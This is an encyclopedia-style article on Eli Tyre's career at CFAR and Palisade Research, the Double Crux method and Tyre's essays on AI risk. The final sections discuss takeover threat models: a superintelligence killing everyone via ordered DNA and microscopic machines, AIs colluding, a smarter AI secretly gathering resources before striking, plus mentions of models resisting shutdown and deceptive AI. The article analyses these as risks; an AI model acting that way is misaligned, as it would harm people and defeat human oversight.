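# Eli Tyre: Career, Work on Disagreement and Views on AI Risk

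## From CFAR workshops to Palisade Research

Eli Tyre is a strategist, teacher and essayist who works on the risks of advanced AI. They spent five years at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In *Eli's shortform feed*, they wrote that they had probably put more time than anyone else into Double Crux, CFAR's method for working through disagreements. By February 2026 they were Head of Strategy at Palisade Research, an AI risk organisation. They publish most of their writing on the forum LessWrong, and label much of it as drafts, questions or first impressions.

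### The community and its institutions

Tyre has spent almost his entire career in the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and often work on AI risk. Many of them gather around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky created. According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, Yudkowsky set out many of his views in the Sequences, a series of blog posts from between 2006 and 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and that funds much of the work on AI risk.

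CFAR taught better reasoning in person. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. By June 2022 it had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its main programme was a residential workshop of four or five days, made up of short classes and paired exercises. In one class, goal factoring, participants list what they want from an activity and then ask whether something else would achieve it better. Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of various kinds. It later counted roughly 1,900 people who had attended a programme of four and a half days or longer.

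### From 2015 to Palisade

According to Palisade Research, Tyre began focusing professionally on AI risk in 2015. From 2016 to 2021 they worked at CFAR as an instructor and curriculum developer. They also had a side project on difficult disagreements, for which they offered free mediation to people around CFAR and MIRI. Tyre said the offer was partly a way to get feedback. When a real conversation got stuck at a point their methods could not handle, they tried to work out what had gone wrong and designed something new to try. They mainly used Double Crux, but also drew on Nonviolent Communication and other schools of facilitation.

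Tyre has also done contract work for several related organisations, including MIRI, Lightcone Infrastructure (which runs LessWrong), the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (a nonprofit that supports research on threats to human survival) and the Atlas Fellowship (a programme for talented secondary-school students). Palisade's biography lists these contracts without dates, so some may overlap with his CFAR years.

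Palisade tests how well leading AI models can carry out cyberattacks and whether people can keep control of such models, for instance by checking whether a model resists being shut down. In February 2026, its team page listed Tyre as Head of Strategy but gave no start date or description of the role. Palisade's plans give some idea of what strategy might involve there. In its appeal for donations, Palisade Research (2025) said it wanted to explain the "strategic picture" of AI risk to the public through video, keep briefing policymakers, and study what drives and motivates AI systems.

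Tyre also supports grantmaking at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money to work on the long-term survival of civilisation. The fund is also one of Palisade's backers. In December 2025, when Palisade had about seven months of money left, the fund had promised to match donations to it up to $1,133,000. Tyre's employer therefore depends partly on a fund whose grantmaking Tyre supports. Palisade discloses both roles in its short biography of Tyre. Such overlaps are common in a field this small, and the fund had also supported CFAR.

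### The AIRCS workshops and the dispute over CFAR

Tyre's fullest public account of their workshop years came out of an argument about new CFAR workshops. In the autumn of 2025, after CFAR had been dormant for about five years, Salamon announced two pilot workshops on LessWrong. One of the first replies came from Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, until 2019. He wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going, because he did not trust some of the people running the event to look after participants.

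Asked for his reasons, Sabien said that people at such a retreat are vulnerable because they spend days examining their own goals and mental habits, away from home, among strangers, with instructors who clearly outrank them. He said he had directly observed that certain staff "did not reliably have the best interests of participants at heart". According to him, they had other agendas, often unstated, and might put a participant's interests second, third or lower. He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, but he objected to the cases where a staff member saw some use for a person. He gave no names or incidents, saying that he did not want to tear the social fabric needlessly.

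Tyre replied that sharing details would be better for the social fabric than withholding them. With details, readers could judge for themselves, and some might decide that a particular act was not a problem. The people being criticized could respond to specific points, whereas a general accusation would leave "an unanswerable miasma that hangs over the org forever". He acknowledged that Sabien might not be free to share what he knew. Sabien answered that he had already considered all this and was being as specific as his constraints allowed.

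Tyre had made a similar request of the accused party in an earlier dispute. In 2023 former employees accused Nonlinear, a small EA organisation, of mistreating them, and Nonlinear asked readers to withhold judgement until it could assemble its evidence. On the EA Forum, posting as Elityre, Tyre wrote that listing the false claims should take less than an hour, even if proving them false took days, and that readers could then say which items would change their view. Without such a list, Tyre found the plea less credible and raised the possibility that Nonlinear was getting its story straight. In both disputes Tyre wanted separate claims that could be checked individually, which is close to what Double Crux requires of two people who disagree. As Sabien's answer illustrates, the request is harder for an accuser with confidences to keep than for an organisation defending its own record.

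Salamon rejected Sabien's charge. She said she had felt a duty of care towards participants, and that when she had an agenda, such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told the person concerned. Tyre wrote that this broadly matched their experience of working with her. They thought the tensions had been sharpest at the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops.

These programmes openly recruited for MIRI. Tyre recalled that the website said so, and believed that all or most participants had passed a technical interview before being invited. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), CFAR also publicly invited questions about how AIRCS-type events related to its ordinary workshops and why it recruited for research on AI alignment. Tyre described the workshop as a stage in a long job interview. Staff and participants assessed each other, and participants to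 some extent absorbed the culture of MIRI and the rationalists.

It was a strange interview, though. About a quarter of the content was Circling, a group practice in which people sit together and say what they are feeling and noticing in the moment, often about one another. Staff were also trying to help participants on the participants' own terms, including with inner conflicts and philosophical confusions. Tyre thought that assessing participants and helping them were compatible aims, but sometimes in tension. An instructor might spend several days in deep personal conversation with someone, trying to support them, then fairly quickly agree in a staff meeting that the person did not make the cut. Tyre said this could feel callous. The staff discussed the problem at the time, and Tyre thought they handled it well overall.

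Tyre said that, as far as they knew, the staff never exploited, mistreated or failed to do right by an AIRCS participant. Most people had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and Tyre believed that the others mainly felt they had wasted their time. Tyre added that they could speak only from their own perspective, might have missed incidents or subtle dynamics, and would welcome specific information to the contrary.

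Tyre's agreement with Salamon counts for something against Sabien's criticism, because Tyre worked alongside the people in question for years. But Tyre was also one of the staff being assessed, and a candidate whom the staff had rejected after days of intimate conversation would have had little reason to bring a grievance to those same staff. The AIRCS account also addresses a somewhat different charge. Sabien complained mainly about agendas that staff kept to themselves, which he said went beyond AI, whereas the main agenda at AIRCS was on the website. Another commenter pointed out that declaring a conflict of interest usually doesn't make people less biased.

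Salamon later maintained that CFAR's staff had met ordinary standards of honesty and care, and that the workshops were probably good for participants on balance. But she also suspected that a number of people had suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook or taste, in ways that neither they nor the staff could easily track. Harm of that sort produces no incident to report, so it is compatible with Tyre's statement that they knew of no incident, and Tyre's caveat about subtle dynamics allows for it. In the announcement CFAR published, Salamon also wrote that in 2020 she had come to think that her work at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI relied too much on getting many people to adopt the same picture of the world.

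The thread does not settle who was right about CFAR, because Sabien's evidence stayed private and Tyre's is an insider's honest recollection of a single workshop series.

### Where Tyre publishes

Tyre's full-length posts have become rare. Of the twenty most recent, thirteen date from between July 2020 and the end of 2021, three from 2022, three from 2023 and one from March 2024. The 2024 post, a short piece on how well evolution aligned humans to social status, was still the newest full post on Tyre's LessWrong profile in October 2025.

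Eight of the twenty are questions to other readers. Some are practical, such as why Britain had moved to a twelve-week gap between COVID-19 vaccine doses. One, from March 2021, asks how to prepare for the last stretch before transformative AI and belongs with Tyre's main essays on AI strategy. The others cover cryonics, quick numerical estimates, the decision to go to war and software for managing computer windows. "Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs" (2022) was the best received, with 146 points from readers.

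Since then Tyre has written mostly in the shortform and in comments under other people's posts. The shortform began around 2019 and had 324 comments by October 2025, counting other people's replies. Many early entries excerpt or announce posts on Tyre's own blog, often with a warning. An essay on the Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation is labeled "a middling argument". Tyre had hoped that the strategists' mistakes would hold lessons for people now trying to prevent a catastrophe, but found less than expected and put the project aside. A post on mental energy opens with a note that further research had already shown its basic categories to be wrong in important ways. Tyre once proposed that LessWrong turn popular shortform entries into ordinary posts and let authors switch the feature off.

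Tyre's notes on computer chips are an example of these unfinished pieces. In the spring of 2024, Tyre and Jacob Lagerros made an impromptu trip to Taiwan to learn about the chip supply chain. Around the same time, Tyre read *Chip War*, a history of the industry. Tyre never finished the planned blog post, but eventually posted a lightly edited draft, remarking that much of it now seemed basic.

Most of the draft is about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, including those that train leading AI models. Tyre traces its position to the split between designing chips and manufacturing them. Small chip designers used to rent spare factory capacity from competitors like Intel. Morris Chang, whom the Taiwanese government had approached to build up a national industry, bet that these firms would prefer a manufacturer with no designs of its own. Software then made chips easier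 to design, while shrinking transistors made them harder to manufacture, and both trends favoured the split. Tyre describes the resulting industry as fiercely competitive, with the winner able to charge monopoly prices, but also unusually cooperative. A new machine is useless unless it fits everyone else's processes, so firms agree years ahead on which technology to pursue and invest in their own suppliers. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

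Some of the draft needs checking. Tyre estimates that TSMC accounts for between 5 and 25% of Taiwan's economy and includes a reminder to double-check the figure. A bigger mistake is Tyre's understanding that no company had ever come from behind to overtake the leaders in the race for the smallest transistors. TSMC trailed Intel for decades and passed it in the late 2010s. This matters for anyone planning around the supply chain, because the lead could change again.

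## Double Crux, and doubts about rationalist practice

Double Crux is a method for two people who disagree and want to find out why. Each looks for cruxes, which are beliefs that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about them. If both people have the same crux, it is a double crux, and they argue about that instead of the original question. In an example from LessWrong, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other doesn't. If both would change their minds about swimming on learning they were wrong about the crocodiles, they have found a double crux.

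CFAR originated Double Crux, which was in its curriculum by October 2015, and Duncan Sabien wrote it up. Tyre developed it further, mostly by teaching it. Tyre ran half-day and full-day test sessions at weekends, and built exercises for the skills that participants turned out to lack. They were also the main developer of "Finding Cruxes", a class that CFAR taught as preparation for Double Crux. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien says the class gave people concrete ways to examine the structure of their own beliefs. Nobody had written the class up when that chapter appeared online. In 2020, Tyre described the core technique in a short post, *The Basic Double Crux pattern*.

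### The basic pattern

Tyre describes a conversation between two participants, with a facilitator to help because beginners find it hard to steer a conversation while also examining their own beliefs. The facilitator checks that they have understood the first person's point, then asks whether it is a crux for that person. Next they ask the second person whether they believe the point, and finally whether it would be a crux for them too.

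In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, while Alex drinks it all the time and thinks more people should. Barbra's reason is that tea causes cancer. The facilitator repeats this back, Barbra confirms it, and the facilitator asks whether Barbra would be fine with people drinking tea if it didn't cause cancer. Barbra says yes, so the cancer claim is a crux. Alex thinks the claim is crazy but, when asked to set aside how likely it seems, agrees that people shouldn't drink tea if it did cause cancer. They high-five, write down their double crux, and start again on the question of whether tea causes cancer.

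At this point neither of them has changed their mind, but they agree that people shouldn't drink tea if it causes cancer, and that tea is fine if it doesn't. Sabien counts this kind of agreement as winning, even if the argument continues. They are left with the question of whether tea causes cancer, which medical research can answer, unlike "is tea bad?" A harder dispute may take several rounds, each with a deeper crux, before the two people reach something they can settle and work back up to the original question. Tyre wrote that doing this, and finding that you have changed your mind, "is like magic".

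Alex and Barbra give the most convenient possible answers, but Tyre warns that real people often don't. Each move can take fifteen minutes. The first is often the hardest, because most people talk around their point for many paragraphs, and the facilitator has to find a short statement that they enthusiastically accept as complete. Tyre added this warning after a Zoom training session in which two people disagreed about whether advertising was bad on balance. The double crux they found was how bad the bad parts of advertising were, which passed the test but was nearly the same disagreement in different words.

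Tyre's pattern differs from the procedure in the handbook. Sabien lists five steps: find a disagreement, make it specific, look for double cruxes, check that the one you found feels right to both people, and repeat. For the third step, each person can list their own cruxes and then compare lists. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, also from 2020, Tyre said they didn't endorse following those steps in that order. They had found double cruxes usually emerge when someone checks whether the point their partner has just made would change their own mind.

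### Mediating real disputes

Tyre estimated that about 60% of the techniques they used in their free mediation came from Double Crux. They preferred to schedule at least four hours, and spent most of that time on things other than finding cruxes. People got defensive, or felt they had to stand up for something important. Often Tyre was just trying to understand one person well enough to translate their view into the other's terms.

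The second move, asking whether a point is a crux, can fail completely. One reader pointed out that if you ask people to suppose that vaccines cause autism, many will just reply that vaccines don't cause autism. Tyre agreed that this was a difficulty and thought some people might be unable to answer such questions. Even people who can answer them find it harder as a conversation gets heated. In public, admitting that a claim would change your mind can sound like endorsing the claim.

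Tyre thought a skilled pair could sometimes get past this, and described a conversation from that week. A few hours in, Tyre asked a friend whether it would change their view of the Black Lives Matter protests if the leaders were wrong about how to bring about social change. The conversation drifted, Tyre asked again, and when it drifted a second time Tyre gently pointed this out. The friend turned out to see the protests partly as an expression of long-endured pain, and thought it would be wrong to suppress that whether or not the strategy worked. So the leaders' strategy was not a crux. Tyre had thought of the protests only as strategy, and came away with a different picture. Tyre called this "easy mode", since the two trusted each other and the friend had practised related techniques.

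Most people who learned Double Crux had far less help than that. The class at a CFAR workshop lasted about an hour, and Tyre doubted that most participants learned the skill in that time. Tyre thought they could teach the basics in about three hours, but was highly skeptical of teaching most of the important skills except more or less one-on-one and in person. In their view, the class's main achievement was spreading the word "crux". Tyre's priority was methods for trained specialists, which might let people working on existential risk resolve disagreements they currently couldn't resolve at all.

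### Being specific, and being caught out

Tyre attributed about 60% of the power of Double Crux to being specific. In an example from Sabien's handbook, instead of arguing about whether you should be more outgoing, you discuss whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning. Tyre guessed that about half of disagreements disappear at this stage, though less often than people think. These numbers are impressions from practice. Tyre published them in a list of current beliefs, most of which they said they would not defend or substantiate there.

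In the same list, Tyre worried that LessWrong readers would misuse specific questions to catch people out. Tyre wrote that people rarely change their minds when they feel trapped in an inconsistency, but often do when someone makes them feel understood and then offers relevant evidence. So it is usually better to help the other person state their view as well as possible, even if you suspect it is wrong.

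One reader objected that anyone using Double Crux presumably wants to find their own mistakes. The reader argued that pointing out a real inconsistency in someone's position does them a favour, and that helping them to "substantiate" a view that can't be substantiated wastes everyone's time. I expect both points to hold for different people, but you have to understand what someone means before you can tell whether you have found an inconsistency or misread them.

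### Beliefs that rest on many things

A more basic objection is that double cruxes are rare. One critic argued that on most difficult questions, a reasonable person's view rests on many considerations, none of them decisive. An atheist who stopped accepting the argument from evil would probably remain an atheist, and a believer who came to accept it might well keep believing. Even when each person has a crux, their cruxes may differ.

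The critic also proposed a test. Suppose that C is a crux for B in the strict sense, so that giving up C would mean giving up B. Then B can't be true without C, and your confidence in C must be at least as high as your confidence in B:

P(C) ≥ P(B)

If you are 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad, and your crux is that it would cause a recession, of which you are 60% sure, your beliefs are inconsistent. A 40% chance of no recession implies at least a 40% chance that raising taxes would not be bad. The critic offered to bet, at odds of five to one, that people trained in the technique would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases. A member of CFAR's staff wasn't sure that the prediction was wrong, and replied that being a crux is a matter of degree. That is a sensible way to use the word, but it concedes much of the critic's point, because a crux is then hard to distinguish from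 an important consideration.

Tyre replied that many considerations often depend on one. Alice and Bob might each have fifty reasons, with nearly all of Alice's supporting one side and nearly all of Bob's supporting the other. This would be a strange coincidence if the reasons were independent. More likely, some underlying belief produces the pattern, and that belief is the crux. In an earlier exchange, Tyre had compared this to believing that gravity accelerates objects at about 9.8 metres per second squared. You might believe this because of textbooks, school experiments and the authority of science, but all of these become irrelevant if you learn that you are on the moon.

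In one real example, two people were arguing about open borders when one was surprised to learn that the other expected immigration to stay almost the same. The two settled that point with available statistics and a rough estimate.

The argument about Alice and Bob is a good reason to look for a common source, but finding one doesn't always help. The source may be a general outlook built up over decades, which people won't revise in an afternoon. Tyre had a second method for disputes with many considerations. The participants write down all the important ones, check that each is relevant and that nothing is missing, and then discuss them one at a time, splitting them into smaller ones where necessary. Tyre insisted on using paper and having a firm but gentle facilitator. People almost always try to jump between points, and will only concentrate on one if they can see that the others are on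 the list.

This is close to what the critic had recommended, based on watching very good philosophers argue. The philosophers named their strongest considerations, ranked them by how much each might change someone's confidence, and worked down the list. Neither procedure needs a double crux. Tyre had broadly agreed with the critique, and said at the time they were unconvinced Double Crux was the best framework. Tyre more often used a one-sided approach in which the other person didn't need to know any method.

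Some beliefs are also difficult to lay out for inspection. In *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs*, Tyre defined a public belief as one that you justify with evidence and reasoning that others can follow, implying that any sensible person who looked would agree. A private belief is one you don't expect others to share in this way. Tyre thought that Double Crux nearly always involved two people's intuitions, so it often reaches private beliefs. Tyre suggested inventing many examples and varying the details to see exactly when the intuition changes, but didn't claim that this always works.

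A reader of Tyre's post questioned the distinction, citing Aumann's agreement theorem. According to the theorem, under idealised conditions, rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions can't go on disagreeing, because each opinion is evidence. The reader conceded that real conversations rarely meet those conditions, and that people might need something like Tyre's distinction in practice.

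### The evidence for Double Crux

Few people outside CFAR's circle have reported trying the technique. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observed that it had hardly spread beyond that circle, and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. Skeptics asked for public examples. Supporters answered that people speak more freely on a private walk. That is true, but outsiders can't check a private conversation. Two LessWrong users eventually published an example, though the critic of cruxes thought it contained only important considerations, not cruxes.

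A rationality meetup in Chicago tried Double Crux with what one participant called moderate success. Members read out contentious opinions until they found people who disagreed, then split into pairs, each with a blackboard. They spent about 15 minutes on a first double crux, after which most of the conversations broke down. Another group of friends practised on invented disagreements and often went blank. For instance, they all supported organ donation and struggled to imagine why anyone wouldn't. This fits Tyre's view that Double Crux works best when two people have strong intuitions about a real decision they must make together.

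CFAR had somewhat better data. It surveyed 124 workshop participants after they had tried the technique in pairs for about 20 minutes. Just under half said they had found a double crux. Participants rated the value of their conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average, with 8.1 among those who had found a double crux and 7.6 among the others. The gap was about twice as large between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement and people who hadn't (8.1 against 7.1). So having something worth arguing about seems to have affected how people felt afterwards more than finding a double crux did. The survey had no comparison group, and high ratings don't show that the conversations brought people closer to the truth.

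The closest thing to a controlled test of Double Crux took place at a single workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught the technique to half the participants, while Sabien taught the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. According to Sabien, the Double Crux group did noticeably better when participants later tried to resolve disagreements. But he acknowledged that the result could be confounded because he had not pressed his own group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. If Tyre is right that most of the technique's power comes from being specific, that omission could explain much of the difference.

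*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* outlined a controlled trial. Participants would assign probabilities to the answers of multiple-choice questions, and the researcher would pair people who disagreed. One group of pairs would get no advice, a second general advice on productive disagreement, and a third an online lesson in Double Crux. After talking for at least half an hour, everyone would assign probabilities again and receive more money for greater accuracy.

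The main measure was how much each person had learned in bits, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their new odds on the right answer to their old odds. Someone who went from odds of 1:2 to odds of 2:1 would have multiplied their odds by four, and so gained two bits. The plan was to start with at least 30 people in each group. Comparison with the second group would have shown whether Double Crux beats ordinary good advice about cooperating, listening and asking questions. But that advice didn't include being specific, so the trial would have had the same weakness as the workshop comparison.

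No one appears to have published results from this trial or from any other controlled test of Double Crux. Sabien's handbook chapter describes the technique as preliminary and not formally studied. The reports make it plausible that Double Crux helps some pairs, especially with a good facilitator, but they can't show whether any benefit comes from the search for a shared crux or from the habits that surround it.

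### Does overcoming bias make you weaker?

People using Double Crux are supposed to reveal which facts would defeat their position. Sabien noted that someone trying to win has every reason to hide those facts, for example by burying their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points. In a list of beliefs about Double Crux, Tyre observed that incentives strongly influence what people believe, which made Tyre less optimistic about such tools.

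In a shortform piece, Tyre extended the worry to rationality in general, offering the idea as "a frame to try on" rather than a settled view. In this frame, most failures of rationality are motivated reasoning, meaning that people reach the conclusions that suit them, and this usually serves their interests. Everyone is constantly negotiating for money, status and support, and sincerely believing in your own case helps you press it. A rationalist who works to overcome self-serving bias would then be weakening their own negotiating position, which would contradict a popular slogan in the community, that rationality is "systematized winning".

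Tyre limited the argument to certain parts of life. Accuracy is useful in physics, mathematics, philosophy and finance, and for anyone who wants to find policies that improve general welfare. Motivated reasoning may work better for someone who mainly wants personal resources and gets them by winning people over. It would be best to reason accurately only where accuracy is useful, but it isn't clear that anyone can do this on purpose, since you would have to know which of your beliefs to leave uncorrected.

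The most developed reply is *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, which began as a response to Tyre's piece. It disputes the assumption that motivated reasoning evolved because it helped people negotiate. People also do it when there is nobody else to persuade, as when someone playing a computer game at ten at night tells themselves that half an hour more won't hurt. They also invent excuses when an apology would obviously serve them better. The essay proposes that human brains have an old short-range planner and a much newer long-range one, and that the old one has learned to trick the new one. Motivated reasoning would then be a defect that evolution hasn't had time to fix.

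A commenter objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket without any obvious short-term reward. Another commenter thought motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because a mind that seeks pleasant thoughts will naturally avoid unpleasant ones.

The game and the apology are good evidence that self-deception often hurts the person doing it. They don't show that it never helps in a negotiation, and even by the essay's account, someone who comes home two hours late may defend the choice better if they believe it was justified. Why bias evolved is also a separate question from whether it helps people. On the latter, a former waiter replied to Tyre that recommending the best wine for a guest, even when it was cheaper, generally brought in more tips by the end of the night. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a disadvantage of bias that Tyre's argument leaves out,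 since people deal with each other repeatedly and reward those they can trust.

### Ambition as a way to avoid accountability

Tyre also had doubts about the goals that rationalists and effective altruists choose. In another shortform piece, they argued that working on the biggest problems, such as AI risk, is often easier and safer than the alternatives. You feel important and your friends are excited for you. Feedback is so poor that you never fail completely and visibly, so you learn less. Building a successful dating app, making ten million dollars or getting 10% more homes built in your city sounds more modest, but you would know if you had failed. "Reducing existential risk" is too vague for anyone, including you, to hold you to it. Tyre thought effective altruists would probably do better to work mostly on narrow, tractable things, but added that this was mostly advice to themself.

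One answer is that feedback on the big problems is better than Tyre suggests. A researcher can propose a way to make AI safe, try to break it, and ask whether the same flaw would break other proposals. This is slower than counting new homes, and the results are harder to judge, but it still shows people that they were wrong. It also requires them to attack their own ideas honestly, and another commenter suspected that some alignment researchers were too prone to confirmation bias to do that.

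Another commenter worried about the opposite mistake: if everyone picks goals because they are easy to measure, they may make steady progress on things that don't matter. The commenter thought funders of AI safety already favoured technical work, probably because its success is easier to judge. But the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that antigravity is not an important problem, however valuable it would be, because nobody has a way to attack it. By the same reasoning, a huge problem may be a bad choice for someone who can't tell whether their work on it is real.

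The disagreement is therefore partly about how far vast goals can be made testable. Palisade's experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down are one attempt to make such a goal testable, since each could contradict what the researchers expected. But a clear result doesn't show how much the risk of extinction has changed, which is the feedback Tyre found missing.

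## Preparing for the last years before superintelligence, and acting first

Feedback on AI risk might improve as powerful AI gets closer. In March 2021, Tyre posted a question on LessWrong about a claim they sometimes heard, that it is hard to tell which alignment work (work on making AI systems do what people intend) is useful while transformative AI is still far away. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. On this view, most alignment work will happen in the last few years or months before it arrives, when researchers can experiment on systems much like the ones they need to align.

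People usually said this to argue that present research matters mainly because later research will build on it. Tyre thought there were other ways to help whoever would be working at the end, a period Tyre called "final crunch time", and asked what those people would wish they had prepared. Tyre labelled the post as brainstorming and explored what would follow if the claim were true, without defending it.

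### Getting ready for final crunch time

Alignment researchers would need access to the most advanced AI projects, and enough standing there for developers to use what they found. Their work would also differ from alignment research in 2021, which was mostly theoretical. Tyre gave two reasons for this. First, patching visible failures may just push a capable system towards failures nobody can recognise, so some researchers wanted a theory of intelligence close to mathematical proof. Second, there were no powerful systems to experiment on, an obstacle that would disappear in final crunch time. Tyre added that theory often follows practical engineering, so experiments might help even if researchers ultimately need proofs.

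Tyre imagined a sandbox in which researchers could quickly build many AI designs, train them in different ways and see how they behaved. Another AI would observe these experiments and look for general principles of alignment. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to extract what that AI had learned. A theorem prover would then turn the principles into precise criteria for judging new designs.

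People could also start learning useful fields immediately, so that they would not have to spend final crunch time studying them. Tyre suggested machine learning, the mathematics of probability and causality, computer security, neuroscience and geopolitics. Geopolitics would matter if the best technical approach turned out to depend on the balance of power.

Tyre suggested that people practise working at full capacity by spending a week or a month each year doing research with no regard to cost. He thought they might work better with someone always nearby to talk problems through with, which would be worth a full salary in final crunch time but not in ordinary life. He also thought people should experiment to find out how much rest lets them produce the most. He warned that ambitious people tend to take the least rest they can function on, and recalled Yudkowsky's remark that his own research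 seemed better after two days off.

Tyre expected new AI tools to arrive once a month or faster, and worried that people would use only the features that resembled their old tools. Tyre suggested competitive games with unfamiliar tools, and having some people work full-time on turning AI advances into workflows and teaching them to researchers. But quick adoption only helps if the tools are good. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes a system that an alignment team built to speed up its own research. The system didn't give the researchers a useful boost, though it did help them collect examples of how automated alignment research goes wrong.

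Tyre also considered how people would cope. A few hundred researchers might feel that the whole future depended on them, and might deceive themselves or become frantic or depressed. Tyre didn't know how to train people to stay steady, but suggested meditation and studying cultures in which people had to act while they and their families were in danger.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, replied with a way to practise some of this. He and others at the research group AI Impacts had discussed "fire drills", in which they would spend a day or a week pretending that, say, DeepMind had announced a system that passes the Turing test. The demonstration would be a week away, two journalists would want interviews, and the AI safety community would be holding an emergency meeting that evening. Kokotajlo also proposed "snap drills", in which a team suddenly tries to achieve its next two months' goals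 in a week. AI Impacts had never got around to trying a drill. Another reader asked who would decide that final crunch time had begun, since people who hadn't settled this in advance might waste much of the time arguing about it.

Tyre later regretted the name. Yudkowsky had said that humanity was already in crunch time, like students in the hour before a final exam, and Tyre had added "final" to distinguish the last stretch. Readers left out the word, which obscured Yudkowsky's point that the urgent preparation should be happening now. Tyre considered renaming the post after the "AI endgame", but thought this suggested the last moves of a grand strategy, whereas Tyre expected something more like people frantically trying to hack together a passable solution.

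The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes did use the word, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, and gave reasons to doubt the claim Tyre started from. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Byrnes agreed that some safety work has to wait, since nobody can test code that doesn't exist yet. But he argued that researchers at the end will be in a hurry, because someone less careful may release AGI first. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't make research go ten times as fast, and new concepts can take years to develop and more years to win acceptance. Even a researcher who can reliably reproduce a deceptive AI's behaviour may not know how to fix it, or may find that the only fix is to start again with a different design.

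This is a good argument against postponing research, but Tyre hadn't recommended postponing it. It is a reason to doubt that most of the useful work will come at the end. It also strengthens the case for Tyre's list, because a team in a hurry has the least time to learn a new field or find out that it has been resting too little.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that an earlier endgame might go better because, if AI does much of the research, a larger share of that research might go to alignment. With three leading companies, one of them focused on safety, the share might be about a third. Two years later, with several more competitors, it might be an eighth. The reader stressed that this relied on many assumptions, including that AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous.

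### When someone would have to act first

Good preparation at one company doesn't help if another company builds a dangerous system. Yudkowsky's answer is a pivotal act, an action that prevents anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Tyre's October 2023 essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* examines when such an act would be necessary. Tyre called the essay "semi-half baked" and said it reached no novel conclusions.

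Yudkowsky had described how a superintelligence might kill everyone. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins, persuades someone to mix the proteins, and ends up with microscopic machines that spread around the world and strike everyone at once. Tyre asked which features of this story make it fatal to wait, and found three:

- **Offence dominance:** attacking is easier than defending. If people could just as easily build microscopic machines that stopped the attack, they could rely on defence.
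- **Intelligence-advantage dominance:** a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a large disadvantage in resources. Tyre imagined two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, and asked how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to compensate. If it needs only a few, people could hold off a smarter AI with numbers.
- **Low start-up costs:** the attacker needs little money or material. Nuclear weapons are very hard to defend against, but they require scarce uranium and complicated processing, which has helped limit them to about nine countries.

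Tyre then combined these into a condition. A pivotal act is necessary if there is some form of conflict that

(favours attack OR favours the more intelligent side) AND (is cheap OR can be hidden)

The argument doesn't require all three properties. A weapon that is expensive and conspicuous doesn't meet the condition, because governments might ban it. Tyre thought such bans would be unstable, since governments would have to predict each new weapon before AI invented it. Tyre also pointed out that a world capable of such bans could ban AGI instead.

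Tyre thought the condition would probably hold, because an attacker can choose any method while defenders have to be ready for all of them. One weak point is enough. Suppose, with numbers that are purely illustrative and not Tyre's, that there are 20 independent ways to attack, and that each has a 95% chance of favouring defence. The chance that all 20 favour defence is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. With 50 ways it would be about 8%. Independence matters a lot here: if a single advance in defence would block most of the attacks, the chance could be much closer to 95%. Tyre added that new technology keeps changing which side has the advantage, as when longbows and firearms made armoured knights vulnerable. With AI doing the science, they thought the next change might be only months away.

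If the condition didn't hold, many reasonably aligned AIs might together defend against the most powerful one and punish any AI that attacked. But Tyre said this would work only if the most powerful AI wasn't too far ahead of the second most powerful, and if the AIs didn't collude. A smarter AI might also act more slowly, making money from stocks or better products for months or years until it had enough resources to win outright.

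One reader objected that few weapons have strongly favoured the attacker. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine, so by Tyre's reasoning it should have won easily, but it didn't. An advantage in one part of a war may not decide the rest. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost.

Tyre wrote that they were unsure what to think about this, and offered two possible explanations. The first is that attackers usually want to conquer people rather than annihilate them. Russia, for example, has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine completely if it wanted to. Tyre guessed that AIs would fight to the death more often, to prevent future competition for resources. The second is that history may be misleading, because hopelessly one-sided conflicts end quickly or never start, and people remember the more evenly matched ones.

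The nuclear example only partly supports the argument. Nuclear weapons favour attack about as strongly as any weapon in history, yet no country has used one in war since 1945, partly because countries fear retaliation. So even when attack is easier than defence, a country can sometimes rely on deterrence instead of striking first. Deterrence might work less well on AIs, since an AI with copies in many places could survive retaliation.

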